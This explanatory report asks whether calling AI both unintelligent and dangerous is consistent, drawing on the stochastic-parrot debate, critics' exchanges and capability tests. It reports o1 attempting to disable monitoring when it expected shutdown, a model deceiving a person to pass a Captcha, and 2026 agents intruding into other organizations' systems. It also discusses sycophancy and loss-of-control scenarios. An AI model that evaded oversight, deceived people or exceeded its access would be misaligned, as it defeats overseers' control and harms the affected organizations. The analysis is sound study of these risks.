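# Calling AI Unintelligent and Dangerous at the Same Time: Risk Communication, Regulation, Liability and Research Funding

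## Where the two claims come from and who makes them

Public statements about artificial intelligence (AI) often claim both that AI systems do not really think or understand and that they do people serious harm. Williams and Tobin-Miyaji (2026) made both claims in *A New Year’s Resolution for Everyone*, an article from the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a US advocacy group. They wrote that generative AI "does not (and cannot) feel, understand, or intend anything," and that chatbots are, in the words of Colin Fraser, a data scientist at Meta, "designed to trick you" into thinking that someone is there. They also connected chatbot use with delusions, isolation from family, and lawsuits over suicides and homicides.

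This report calls the first claim, that AI systems lack intelligence, understanding, agency or usefulness, capability denial. A speaker may deny one of these four and grant another. It calls the second claim, that AI is dangerous, harm alarm, whether or not the alarm is justified. A statement that joins the two claims, or a person who believes both, has a paired framing. Williams and Tobin-Miyaji deny outright that AI has understanding, feeling or intent. They also partly deny its usefulness, citing an MIT report that 95% of business AI pilots had produced no return. They object to anthropomorphic language (wording that gives human traits or mental states to a machine) because a headline saying that ChatGPT "encouraged" somebody leaves out the company that built it. They want legislators to treat chatbots as products and make their makers liable.

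### What a language model is, and what an agent adds

ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on large language models. A large language model is a mathematical function with a huge number of adjustable values, called parameters. Engineers split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and run the model over an enormous quantity of it, much of it from the internet. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training then adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. It does this by lowering the average of −log p(next token | all the tokens before it), which penalizes confident wrong guesses heavily and confident right ones very little. To produce text, the software draws a token according to these probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. The draw is usually partly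 random, which is why a phrase discussed below includes the word "stochastic".

A model at this stage, called a base model, only continues text. The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"*, a 2026 polemic against the phrase "stochastic parrot", demonstrates this with GPT-2, an early and fairly weak OpenAI model. Given the words "who was the president in 1880", GPT-2 continued the sentence with invented history about a president resigning under fire, without naming anyone. When the writer added a request to answer in iambic pentameter, GPT-2 continued that too, moving on to the correspondence of a Mrs. Taylor.

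Companies therefore train the base model further, which is usually called post-training. Developers increasingly rely on it for improvements, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news report on an international scientific review of AI. One part is instruction tuning, in which the model trains on requests paired with suitable responses until it tends to carry out a request instead of extending it. Another is reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers, people or automatic checks score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. The scores reward accuracy and refusal of some requests, but also user satisfaction. Rewarding user satisfaction is one way a model can become sycophantic, which means it tends to agree with or flatter users even when doing so is inaccurate or against their interests.

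The Argument's writer thinks that describing the finished product as "just" predicting the next word is "highbrow misinformation", the philosopher Joseph Heath's term for claims that are rarely literally false but still mislead. One reader replied that every language model at every stage is a next-token predictor, and that later training merely shifts the distribution of predictions. The reader is right about the mechanism, since the output is still a probability for each possible next token. But after reinforcement learning, those probabilities favor whatever scored well in training, rather than estimating what would come next on some internet page. The phrase "it predicts the next word" omits the role of that scoring.

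An AI agent is a language model running in a loop with tools. The model's output can include commands, such as opening a file or running a program. The surrounding software executes each command, adds the result to the text, and runs the model again until the task is done or somebody stops it. While drafting the article, The Argument's writer was also using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to modify a video game. When the game crashed, the writer told the agent that a screenshot of the error was on the desktop, then went back to work. The agent found the newest screenshot, extracted the error message and changed the code, and the game ran on the next playthrough. An agent's errors can directly affect files, accounts and other people's computers, whereas a chatbot without tools can affect the world only through the person reading it. This difference matters for what a critic can mean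 by "dangerous".

### From ELIZA to the stochastic parrot

People were making the two claims together long before today's AI systems existed. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published ELIZA, a program whose best-known script imitated a psychotherapist. It searched a typed sentence for keywords, then turned the sentence into a question or replied with a stock remark. People wrote its rules by hand, and it learned nothing from data. Williams and Tobin-Miyaji recount that users became attached to it even though they knew they were typing to a machine. Projecting feelings and intentions onto computers is still called the "Eliza effect".

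Weizenbaum was alarmed by people's reactions to ELIZA. In his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, he wrote that brief exposure to a quite simple program could induce delusional thinking in normal people. He also argued that computers ought not to perform some tasks, whether or not they can be made to do them well. Hardly anybody disputes either claim in ELIZA's case, because the program understood nothing and people responded to it as if it did.

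In 2021 four researchers carried the thought over to systems that learn from text. The linguist Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell (who signed as "Shmargaret Shmitchell") asked whether language models could be too big. The metaphor in the title of Bender, Gebru and colleagues, in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, stands for a system that strings together likely sequences of words without reference to what they mean. Only part of the paper concerns meaning, though. Bender (2025), in a set of lecture slides, listed the risks it named:

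- environmental costs, and environmental racism;
- financial costs, and their effect on who can take part in research;
- training data full of "hegemonic viewpoints & worse", with little or no documentation or accountability;
- synthetic text that reproduces systems of oppression;
- synthetic text that misleads people.

The environmental and financial costs would be the same even if language models understood every word. Their lack of understanding mainly explains the items at the end of the list. Readers of fluent prose assume that somebody meant something by it, but according to the paper, nobody did. The text is "not grounded in communicative intent", and it isn't based on any representation of the world or of what the reader is thinking. Salvaggio (2026), an artist and critic sympathetic to the paper, went through this passage line by line and had the most trouble with the claim about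 the reader. Companies use human feedback to fit a model's text to an imagined reader, so he found it hard to say that the text reflects no picture of a reader.

By 2026 the phrase "stochastic parrot" had become a slogan, and two of the paper's authors wrote follow-ups about it. Mitchell's ran under a headline denying that AI is a stochastic parrot. According to Salvaggio (2026), in *Things I Read About AI in 2026*, Mitchell meant that ChatGPT and Claude never were stochastic parrots; he added that most people seem not to know what the term means. Mitchell did not claim that these systems have minds, and explained that language models train on descriptions of people's thoughts and experiences without taking part in the experiences, so a model that has never been camping can produce a paragraph about loving it. A critic on LessWrong, in *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, disputed a post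 that defends the phrase as a name for a logical error, in which people associate fluent language with intelligence and so conclude that a fluent system is intelligent. The critic answered that whether this is an error depends on what counts as intelligence, and that any claim about missing "internal operations" of reasoning must be judged separately.

Bender conceded less. Bender compares current systems to papier-mâché, with training data molded around balloons. The balloons are the several training steps, the user's input, and the system prompt (hidden instructions that a company places before that input). This comparison includes the later training, so it at least answers the complaint that the parrot metaphor describes only base models. In an exchange that Salvaggio reproduced in Cybernetic Forests' *On Flocks*, Bender also said that the parrot metaphor had become a shibboleth, and that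 this was "not unrelated to misogyny". Salvaggio agreed, noting that the one metaphor for language models that has drawn sustained vitriol comes from a paper by a group of women.

### "Fake and sucks" against "real and dangerous"

A sharp public dispute over pairing the two claims took place in December 2024. After attending a conference of AI researchers and policy people, the technology journalist Casey Newton argued in Platformer's *The phony comforts of AI skepticism* that critics of AI fall into two camps. He associated the first with outside commentators, who hold that AI "is fake and sucks", and the second with people who work on or study the systems, who hold that it is "real and dangerous". Newton sided with the second camp.

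In his reconstruction, the first camp reasons that language models predict text and do not grasp concepts as people do, that making them bigger has begun to yield less, and that these limits are permanent, so the industry will never earn back its investment. The camp usually leaves unstated the further conclusions that superintelligence is unlikely to arrive soon, if ever, and that language models will fade as NFTs did.

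Newton countered it with ChatGPT's 300 million weekly users at the time, the quarter-trillion dollars that technology companies planned to spend on infrastructure the next year, and surprising uses that ranged from detecting tuberculosis in a patient's voice to piecing together fragments of the epic of Gilgamesh. As evidence of the danger, he quoted Amazon's chief security officer, who had seen attempted attacks rise from about 100 million to 750 million a day within six or seven months. He also cited a safety test that OpenAI reported in its documentation for the model o1. When the test led o1 to expect a shutdown if it pursued its goal while being monitored, it tried to disable the monitoring 5% of the time. Newton acknowledged that this was probably no reason to panic, since the test let the model act freely.

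User numbers and spending show demand, which is stronger evidence against the claim that AI "sucks" than against the claim that it "does not understand". The Amazon figure counts all attempts and does not isolate the share that AI made possible. Newton feared complacency. He argued that people who focus on what AI does worst will not prepare for improvements in what it does best.

Newton had named one main source for the skeptics' view, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, while conceding that Marcus "doesn't say that AI is fake and sucks, exactly". In *Hard-forked! Casey Newton’s distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism*, Marcus called the opposition a false dichotomy, because a stupid or overrated AI can still be dangerous. He argued that a system blind to facts is useful for propaganda, and that one that makes things up could end up choosing targets for weapons. Marcus considered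 AI obviously real (he uses speech recognition and GPS navigation almost every day), but he thought language models were "wildly overrated" and already dangerous despite their limits. His examples included covert racism, deepfakes, and discrimination in housing and insurance. He also expected more powerful AI, but later and by another route, and said that even a 5% chance that he was wrong about diminishing returns was reason to prepare at once.

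Dave Karpf, an academic critic of the technology industry, gave the skeptics a general argument in *Weighing in on Casey Newton's "AI is fake and sucks" debate*. He distinguished two ways a new technology can fail. It may work as intended, but at a much larger scale and with results nobody expected. Or the market may push it into critical social systems while its flaws remain. His example of the second was ShotSpotter, a network of microphones that is supposed to tell police where a gun has been fired. Early press coverage assumed it worked and worried about surveillance. According to Karpf, it never worked well enough to rely on. Police departments spent millions on it, solved few crimes with it and harassed a lot of Black people, and a 2024 audit found that it wasted New York officers' time. He granted that generative AI works better than ShotSpotter, but said its sellers have much larger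 ambitions for it, in medicine, law and war. He saw the danger in a product that "does not work as-advertised".

Karpf also recommended a reply by the writer Edward Ongweso. Like Marcus, Ongweso thought that Newton's framing was glib and that the skeptics were plainly right if one took their actual arguments seriously. Newton returned to the subject in Platformer's *What I learned from the “AI is fake and sucks” debate* and, according to Karpf, still considered the framing fair.

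In much of this exchange, the writers were talking past each other. Marcus and Karpf defended what serious critics write. Newton worried at least as much that readers would take away the idea that nothing much is coming. Marcus thought that worry was silly because so few AI skeptics are comforting. Nobody in the exchange had asked readers whether skeptical writing comforts them. All four were also writing before agents of the kind in the video-game example were in common use. Doubts about what the systems could do have held up less well since then than the logical point that a bad tool can do damage.

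### After the quarrel

Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna centered their 2025 book, *The AI Con*, on the two claims. They call "AI" a marketing term for a jumble of technologies and artificial intelligence "a con", and the jacket describes the products as "unreliable, ineffective, unjust and dangerous". Their opening cases show how they connect the two claims. Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his daughters in January 2020 after a search of 49 million photographs matched his driver's license to footage of another man's theft. Teenagers use "undressing" apps to make fake pornography of classmates. The Israeli military used a system named The Gospel to multiply its list of targets in Gaza.

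None of these is a chatbot, which is close to Bender and Hanna's point. They argue that calling face matching, image generation and text generation all "AI" makes each look more capable than it is, so people accept automation where they should not. Bender's encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) repeats that the term does not refer to a coherent set of technologies. Bender and Hanna dismiss estimates of the probability that AI will kill everyone. They argue that such estimates flatter the people building the systems and draw attention away from people like Robert Williams.

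The flat denial that AI understands anything spread further than more careful versions of the claim. In The Atlantic in June 2025, Tyler Austin Harper wrote that language models "do not, cannot, and will not 'understand' anything at all", a line that The Argument later picked as its worst take of the week. The Argument objected partly because the claim, if true, would be grounds to dismiss both Silicon Valley's promises and warnings that AI systems might act independently against human interests. Another journalist, Dan Kagan-Kans, argued in late 2025 that the idea of language models as parrots had become the default view across much of the intellectual left, so readers there considered the question of AI's abilities settled.

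Salvaggio's answer to Kagan-Kans, in Cybernetic Forests, is probably the strongest defense of the critics. He argued that scholars who write about hidden labor, accountability, or the extraction and waste behind these systems never needed the systems to be useless, so a model that writes working code does not refute them. He admitted that the straw man "is not from nowhere", since plenty of lazy critics are waiting for the public to notice that the products do nothing. He thought that insisting Claude Code does not work is counterproductive with someone who has a real use for it but would listen to an argument about its environmental impact.

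By September 2026, the left-wing magazine The Nation had published *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (Futrelle, 2026), with a subtitle calling for fear and aggressive regulation. The article followed a summer in which OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their agents had entered other organizations' systems. Futrelle still accepted part of the deniers' position. He wrote that agents are not living beings and cannot feel excitement, though they can certainly act as if they do, and that the agents in question had shown no superhuman intelligence. But he thought their coordination, persistence and lack of ethical restraint were enough to make them dangerous. He also quoted Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%. Researchers such as Hubinger base their case on the danger of AI competently pursuing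 the wrong goal, which does not require feelings or consciousness.

In December, Salvaggio looked back on the same months and called 2026 the year of rogue AI that wasn't. He argued that companies preparing to go public had inflated their valuations with stories of a product so powerful that it might end life on Earth. He scorned the attention paid to Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic with a warning about extinction. In Salvaggio's view, Coxon's evidence amounted to a belief that science fiction must be true. The commercial motive is plausible, but it explains some of the disclosures poorly. According to Futrelle, OpenAI acknowledged one break-in only after Reuters had reported it, and had yet to confirm others.

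Salvaggio is as alarmed as Futrelle. His first examples came from war. He pointed to an essay by Kevin T. Baker on Maven, a military targeting system, and on a strike that killed more than 120 children at an Iranian school, after which reporters debated whether to blame the chatbot Claude. In the passage Salvaggio quoted, Baker argued that talk of "AI error" turned the killing into something better software could have prevented. While Futrelle fears software that nobody controls, Salvaggio fears software that armies and companies direct exactly as they want while the public argues about whether it has a mind of its own.

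## Deciding whether a statement contradicts itself

Futrelle denied that AI agents are living beings or superhumanly intelligent, but still found them dangerous. These claims are consistent, since a program can break into a computer without being alive. It would be contradictory to claim both that a program cannot carry out a plan and that it will plan its way out of human control.

To decide whether a statement contradicts itself, a reader can identify the ability the speaker denies and the harm the speaker warns of, then ask whether the harm could occur without that ability. The statement contradicts itself only if the harm requires that ability. This tests only the logic, so a statement can pass even if both halves are false, and finding that out takes evidence about the AI systems.

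### What "not intelligent" can deny

A speaker who calls AI unintelligent may mean any of these things:

- It is not conscious, so it experiences nothing.
- It does not understand meaning. It arranges words without grasping what they refer to.
- It is unreliable. It does a task well once and badly the next time, or fails when somebody rewords the request.
- It lacks agency, the ability to pursue a goal over many steps and adjust when something goes wrong.
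- It performs tasks badly. Its answers, code or pictures are not good enough for the purpose.

A system can lack one of these and have another. For example, a pocket calculator performs well without understanding anything. *Will AI Harm Us?* (Skorburg, 2026) uses Waymo's driverless taxis to distinguish performance from reliability. Waymo spent over a decade making its cars reliable, starting on easy suburban roads, and by June 2026 they had driven more than 270 million miles with 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the same roads. In contrast, companies released language-model agents that were very capable but whose reliability lagged far behind. Calling such an agent stupid may be fair as a description of its reliability but quite wrong about its best work.

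People who deny that AI is intelligent often leave unclear what they are denying. Norman Lewis, in spiked's *What everyone gets wrong about AI* (2026), wrote that even the most advanced models cannot "think", "reason" or "hallucinate" as humans do. This can mean that models reach their answers by a different process, which hardly anyone disputes, or that their answers are worse. The first claim does not imply the second, since chess programs choose their moves differently from humans and still beat them.

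Luccioni and LaCroix (2026) point out in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* that good performance on a task does not establish the underlying capacity that a word like "intelligence" implies. Proving that a model has no real understanding also doesn't prove anything about what it can do. An essayist in the magazine Persuasion called intelligence a subjective judgment, more like "beauty" or "virtue". A reader questioned the relevance of this and asked whether the essayist denied that the systems were getting better at programming, writing and mathematics.

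One common denial concerns AI's economic gains rather than its abilities. Mounk's *The Peculiar Persistence of the AI Denialists* sorts skeptical press coverage into articles that call chatbots incompetent, articles that call them mere pattern-matchers, and articles that say the promised productivity gains have not arrived. A capable tool can fail to raise productivity because companies use it badly, so a writer can doubt the economic gains and warn of any harm without contradiction.

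### What each harm requires

The table sets seven common warnings against the least that a system must be able to do for the harm to occur.

| Harm | What the system must be able to do | What people supply | A denial that would conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| False medical advice | Produce fluent, confident text | A reader who believes it and acts on it | Only that it cannot write plausibly |
| Biased screening | Output a score or a label | An employer, school or police force that acts on the score | Almost none |
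| Emotional dependence | Keep up a responsive, agreeable conversation | A user who feels that somebody is there | That its conversation engages nobody |
| Targeted persuasion | Write text that suits a particular person and shifts opinions | Personal data, a channel and usually a sponsor | That its writing cannot persuade |
| Expert help with weapons | Answer specialist questions correctly, where the user cannot check | Malice, materials and a workplace | That it cannot perform expert tasks |
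| Unauthorized intrusion by an agent | Find a weakness and carry out many dependent steps | Tools and a network connection | That it lacks agency or technical skill |
| Loss of human control | Pursue an aim for a long time against people who are trying to stop it | Computing power, and perhaps broad access | That it lacks agency, skill or long-run reliability |

In the top rows, people make up for what the system lacks. The system's failure is the harm, so a worse system does more damage. Luccioni and LaCroix give a good example from publishing. Writers have lost book deals over suspicions that they used AI, and Black and nonwhite authors have suffered disproportionately. A more capable detector would have done less harm, since early studies found that software for detecting AI-written text is biased against non-native speakers, and OpenAI withdrew its own detector because it was so often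 wrong.

Emotional dependence requires a little more ability from the system, but ELIZA produced some of it with keyword rules. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) faults the stochastic-parrot literature for treating the language model as a dangerous tool and paying little attention to the user's emotional involvement, which is the main source of the dependence. There is a separate dispute about whether persuasion amounts to manipulation and whether manipulation requires intent.

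Towards the bottom of the table, the harm comes from AI output that works in the real world. A chemical synthesis, for example, works or fails regardless of how convincing the instructions sound. The weapons row also covers two levels of ability. According to *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment* (2025), GPT-4 could already supply accurate information about unconventional weapons that was public but hard to find. The paper describes a further danger that future models might produce original insights for the same purpose. A speaker who says that models only repeat what is on the internet can consistently warn of the first danger but not of the second.

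Reliability matters differently from row to row. If an agent must get 20 steps right in a row, has a 0.9 probability of getting each one right, and makes errors independently, it succeeds with probability 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. An intruder who can easily try 20 times will get in at least once with probability 1 − (1 − 0.12)²⁰, or about 92%. A system trying to escape human control may get only one attempt, because its operators could shut it down after a failure. To have a 90% chance of completing 20 steps on that attempt, it would need a success probability of about 0.995 per step, and escaping would surely take more than 20 steps. These figures are only illustrative, because real agents notice and repair some of their mistakes. A medical chatbot that answers 99% of a million questions correctly still gives 10,000 wrong answers.

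So AI's unreliability explains the medical harm, has little bearing on the intrusion, and is a strong reason to doubt the loss of control. Skorburg similarly argues that the gap between AI's capability and its reliability protects people from an AI takeover for now. But Skorburg does not expect the gap to last, and worries most about how people will reorganize their work around AI to close it.

The last column lists neither consciousness nor understanding. Whether a danger requires understanding, however, depends on the definition. None of the dangers in the table requires an inner grasp of meaning, but the bottom three require the ability to use information correctly in unfamiliar situations. A speaker who says AI lacks understanding in this second sense contradicts themselves if they also warn of those three dangers.

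Some harms are not in the table because they don't depend on what the machine can do. These include the environmental harms named in the parrot paper, to which Bender (2026), in *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of “AI”*, adds ghost work (hidden human labor behind automated products) and exploitative labor practices. Denying that AI has some capability cannot contradict a warning about these harms. Ray and Guest (2026), in *Contra Literacy-Laundering*, go further and say that the issue is not whether language models work but "what kind of working is happening and at whose cost". That position is sound for labor and education, but it does not help with the bottom rows of the table, where the question is mostly whether the system works.

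### Four statements worked through

Cory Doctorow's *AI can't do your job* (Pluralistic, 2025) argues that AI cannot do people's jobs, but that a good salesman can still persuade their employer to replace them with a chatbot that will fail at the work. In his example, the salesman was Elon Musk and the workers were US federal employees. Doctorow denies that AI can perform a whole job, and the harm he describes is that people lose their work and the public gets worse service. The statement is consistent because this harm requires only a persuasive salesman and a credulous employer. If chatbots went on to do those jobs well for years, Doctorow would be wrong, but he still would not have contradicted himself.

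This invented statement contradicts itself: "Chatbots can only repeat what is already online, and they are showing terrorists how to make weapons that no expert has thought of." The speaker denies that models can produce anything new, then warns of a harm that requires them to do so. To be consistent, the speaker could keep the denial and warn about dangerous facts that are public but hard to find, or keep the warning and admit that models can go beyond their sources. The speaker could also say that models cannot produce anything new today but might in two years, but would then need to give a reason to expect the change.

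In *The Danger Isn't That AI Is Too Smart — It's That It's Stupid*, Higdon (2026) wrote that reports of AI systems "breaking loose" are not a sign of superintelligence and demonstrate that AI "is not intelligent enough to follow basic instructions". Whether this is contradictory depends on what "stupid" means. If Higdon means that AI is unreliable, the statement is consistent, and close to what alignment researchers such as Hubinger fear. If Higdon means that AI is generally incapable, the statement conflicts with the reported harm, because a generally incapable program could not get into other organizations' computers. The inference from broken instructions to low intelligence is also incomplete. An agent may process an instruction correctly and still break it because its training rewarded finishing the task more than respecting limits, and more intelligence would not obviously fix that.

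A change of meaning partway through an argument is harder to catch, because each sentence sounds reasonable by itself. In spring 2023, New Lines Magazine's *AI Hype and Panic Are Two Sides of the Same Coin* responded to an open letter that asked whether people should develop nonhuman minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". It replied that there was little evidence of such minds, that as far as anyone could tell the systems "are not conscious", and that ChatGPT was no more conscious than a phone's autocorrect. But whether a system can outsmart people depends on how well it performs, and the reply is about whether it has experiences. A few lines later, the article says instead that chatbots lack "genuine critical thinking skills", and gives this as the reason they reproduce biases.

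The warning about bias is consistent with everything else in the article. The reply to the letter does not address the letter's argument, though the letter's use of the word "minds" made the confusion more likely. The writer also recognized how well ChatGPT could perform, calling it "pretty astonishing" that the program had written working code for the YouTuber Tom Scott in a few seconds.

Companies benefit from a similar shift in meaning. Luccioni and LaCroix mention the term "glosslighting" for when AI developers use human words for narrow technical functions, take advantage of the associations, and deny that they intended them.

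### Why a mediocre system can be dangerous

The best case for holding both claims dates from late March 2023, two weeks after GPT-4's release. In *AI risk ≠ AGI risk*, Marcus noted that much of the literature equated the risk from AI with the risk from superintelligence or from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system with roughly human breadth of ability. He thought large language models had little to do with either and called them an "off-ramp" on the road to AGI. In the near term, he worried about "MAI risk" (for mediocre AI), the risk from unreliable software that huge numbers of people use and that companies connect to the rest of the world.

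Marcus's central claim is that power matters more than intelligence, and that power often comes down to access. A single idiot with the nuclear codes could in principle destroy the world. Marcus pointed out that the company Adept had just raised $350 million to let language models operate practically any software, despite their tendency to make things up. On criminal use, he noted that OpenAI had observed a language model tricking a person into solving a Captcha, the puzzle that websites use to keep out bots, and that Europol had just warned that such models would make phishing faster, more convincing and much larger in scale. He then described how propaganda and terrorism could lead to nuclear war or a deliberate pandemic. He said the probability was not zero but gave no estimate.

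The argument means that the table needs correcting. Loss of control requires great ability only if a system has to overcome resistance to gain access. If people give it access, a mediocre system can do enormous damage, and a speaker can warn of that damage while denying that the system has nearly any kind of intelligence. But that danger is closer to a faulty autopilot than to an escape, and a speaker should say which one they mean.

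Two people can disagree about whether neural networks understand the world and still agree about the danger. In *Scientists, Governments, and Corporations Urgently Need to Work Together*, Marcus wrote that Geoffrey Hinton thinks they "understand" the world and that he himself does not, yet both were "really, deeply worried". Although Marcus signed the March 2023 letter calling for a pause, he did not sign the shorter statement about the risk of extinction a couple of months later, according to CGTN's *ChatGPT's human extinction threat 'overblown'* (2023).

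A weak system can be dangerous because people trust it too much, and writers of quite different politics make this argument. In *AI isn't useless. But is it worth it?*, White compared language models to an inexperienced and sometimes sloppy intern. White found them handy for proofreading and simple code, but ranked people's excessive trust in them among their most serious problems, and observed that no number of disclaimers seemed to stop people from using them for legal advice or selling them as therapists. A columnist at the conservative outlet The Blaze likewise thought the danger was less that machines think too much than that "we will trust them too easily". In *Artificial Intelligence and Human Stupidity*, Bergstrom and West called AI a far lesser threat, for the time being, than human stupidity, and compared the situation to computer security, where careless staff have long been a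 bigger problem than broken codes.

Marcus's own list of harms has since moved down the table. In *Will Generative AI do more harm than good?*, Marcus (2026) listed deepfake pornography and phishing alongside a "deluge of hacks". That same October, in *We must recall open-ended AI agents with internet access from the market*, Marcus (2026) demanded that companies withdraw agents until they can fix them, "just like a car with defective brakes". The comparison is apt, but it implies that the agents are capable, since bad brakes are dangerous because the engine works. "Unreliable" still fits a system that breaks into computers, but "mediocre" fits it much less well. By 2024, Marcus had already taken a more defensible position, describing the tools as powerful, though unreliable and untrustworthy, "and therefore dangerous".

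### When a denial outlives the system it described

The best argument against calling AI both unintelligent and dangerous is that, even if all of this is true, people keep relying on the denial of intelligence without rechecking it. Suppose someone learns in 2021 or 2023 that a language model is a stochastic parrot. This explains biased output and invented citations well enough, and because neither harm requires much ability, they have no reason to question it. When the warnings shift to weapons and intrusions, they still believe the denial, though nobody has asked whether it ever applied to the abilities those harms require or whether it is still true. They then either dismiss the new warnings because "it's only autocomplete" or accept them and hold two conflicting beliefs.

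*The inconvenient truth about artificial intelligence* (The Irish Times, 2026) makes a complaint of this kind about critics whose anxieties over capitalism, jobs and the environment were "fully justified" but whose writing was "curiously uninformed about the technology". The complaint is about a whole discourse and doesn't show that any particular author contradicted themselves.

A 2026 essay in The Philosophical Salon accuses Bender and Hanna's *The AI Con* of resting on the "incompatible premises" that AI tools do not work and that they take commissions from translators and illustrators, replace concept artists at film studios, and have flooded the magazine Clarkesworld with so many stories that it suspended submissions. If the output were garbage, the essayist argues, nobody would want it.

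Not all of the examples support the charge of contradiction. Clarkesworld's editors did not want the stories, and large amounts of unwanted text can do harm even if the text is bad. Newsrooms can replace editors with AI that does worse work if managers accept worse copy. The concept artists are a stronger example, because a studio sees the AI's pictures before using them and continues to use AI. But the book, in the sentence the essayist quotes, denies that AI works or is helpful "for an overwhelmingly large portion of people living on the earth today", and a film studio can profit from a product that does nothing for most of humanity.

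The essayist makes a stronger case with a 2024 lecture in which, according to the essay, Bender said that a language model's correct answers are right by pure chance, so one might as well consult a Magic 8 Ball. Taken literally, that is inconsistent with skilled people losing steady work to the model's output. Bender's position in NonZero's *The Case Against AI* (2026), that AI will not take your job but will make it worse, avoids most of this inconsistency.

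Often the conflict lies in the reason given for a denial. One example is "it only predicts the next word, so it cannot plan". If that inference were valid, no language-model agent could find a weakness in a network and exploit it step by step. Once agents have done so, the inference has failed, and the speaker cannot use it to dismiss loss of control. Loss of control might still be unlikely, but the speaker needs another argument to show that.

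People who fear advanced AI also call AI both weak and dangerous, which is consistent as long as they mean that current systems are weak and later ones will be dangerous. Nate Soares, who argues that sufficiently advanced AI would kill everyone, said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that current AI systems that try to escape in the lab are not close to succeeding, and that the danger comes from making them smarter. Both he and the skeptics have to keep rechecking their claims about what AI can't do, because companies are trying hard to make it more capable.

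### Does alarm advertise the product?

Luccioni, of the Sustainable AI Group, and LaCroix, of Durham University, argue that people who are alarmed by "AI" end up promoting its abilities. This reverses the usual complaint, which is that people who deny AI's abilities have no grounds for being alarmed by it.

They start from the sociologist Stanley Cohen's idea of a moral panic, in which officials and the press inflate a minor threat and blame it on a despised group. In AI's case, they say, the loudest warnings come from the chief executives, chief scientists and investors of the companies that make it. They argue that announcing that a technology can destroy civilization certifies its "immense power, inevitability, and, therefore, market value". Protesters who attack AI as a single menace repeat the companies' picture of it, even though the word covers methods, models, applications, infrastructure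 and machines that do not exist. In *AI will not "launch" again*, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson (2026) also criticizes the word, writing that "AI" is "not a good name for our problems", which on her list include elections, inequality and the climate.

If the word "AI" is too vague, the first step is to identify the system each claim is about. "AI is stupid" may be about a chatbot, while "AI is dangerous" is about face recognition. In that case the claims neither contradict nor support each other, and together they do not form a single argument. Luccioni and LaCroix recommend naming the exact tool, and note that a huge language model and a small, efficient program can both help detect breast cancer, but with vastly different environmental impacts. A warning about AI can still be specific. Someone who warns that agents built on language models have entered other companies' networks has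 named the system, the ability and the harm.

The charge that warnings about AI advertise it applies to part of the table. Saying that a model might escape human control credits it with great ability, but saying that a chatbot gave a patient false advice, or that a detector wrongly accused a novelist, does nothing to promote the technology. A critic who thinks the systems are feeble should therefore be wary of citing the dangers in the bottom rows for effect, because those warnings imply abilities the critic says the systems lack.

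A company may profit from describing its product as dangerous, so its description is weak evidence by itself. Outside tests, court records and reports from the organizations affected deserve more weight. But the danger may still be large, just as burglary is a real risk even though locksmiths profit from warning about it. Companies can also fairly reply that they would deserve more blame if they had found a hazard and kept quiet. A commercial motive doesn't explain everyone's warnings either, since Marcus wants the products off the market.

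In two places, the paper gives a verdict or a motive where it should give evidence about the risk. Luccioni and LaCroix define a moral panic as outrage that "far exceeds objective harms". Anyone who applies the label has therefore already judged how large the harm is, but they call catastrophic scenarios speculative without estimating the risks. They also argue that talk of catastrophe draws attention away from energy, water and labor. Their paper is theoretical and does not measure this effect, and some of the evidence they report counts against it. They report that opposition to data centers became one of the most bipartisan issues in the November 2026 US midterm elections, and that San Francisco and New York State had halted construction. This happened in a year full of warnings about extinction.

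Others offer the motive with less supporting argument. Messer's *The death of humanity* (2026) told readers that the death of humanity is not coming and that "Everyone selling you that story is selling you something". It then promised them "the most magical age in human history". The New Lines writer was more careful, suggesting that Musk and the cryptocurrency financier Sam Bankman-Fried gained publicity from predicting an AI apocalypse but allowing that they might believe it. The writer also said that the online community where such fears grew up was not wrong just because it was obsessed with them.

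In *why smart people make weak arguments*, Kumar, Themelis and colleagues find distorting motives on both sides. Executives gain from hype, while academics, writers and artists have livelihoods and status to protect from AI. Kumar and colleagues add that these motives don't prove anyone wrong, since rejecting a claim because of its source is the genetic fallacy.

In July 2026, agents developed by OpenAI got onto the internet to examine datasets at Hugging Face, a platform where people share models and data. Luccioni and LaCroix, discussing this intrusion, object that talk of "rogue" agents recasts OpenAI's security failures as unpredictable quirks of behavior. Their objection is persuasive as a point about blame, because OpenAI built the agents and was responsible for containing them. But poor containment explains only how the agents could reach the outside world. What they managed to do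 there also depended on their abilities, so evidence of OpenAI's carelessness doesn't show that the agents were weak.

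## Checking a denial of capability against current evidence

How capable those agents were is a question of fact, and so are most denials of capability once the speaker names the task, the system, the date and the standard of success. "It is only autocomplete" specifies none of these. It could mean that a free chatbot sometimes gets a tax question wrong, or that no language model will ever prove a new theorem, and evidence about one claim does little to settle the other.

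In October 2026, somebody could have checked this version of the denial: "GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's best public model, cannot solve research problems in mathematics without human help." First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research mathematics, ran almost exactly this test. It gave five AI systems ten problems, 24 hours each and no human input. Thirty experts graded the anonymized solutions, with negative marks to discourage bluffing. GPT-6 Astra solved seven of the ten for $36, so the denial was false.

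The answer depends on which system is tested and what standard is applied. ProofCouncil, a harness (software that organizes repeated calls to a model) built on GPT-6 Astra, solved nine problems for $1,888. A system built on Kimi K3, which anyone can download, made major errors in every submission. The experts found adequate citations in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions, so a skeptic who said "it cannot write a publishable paper" would have had a better case.

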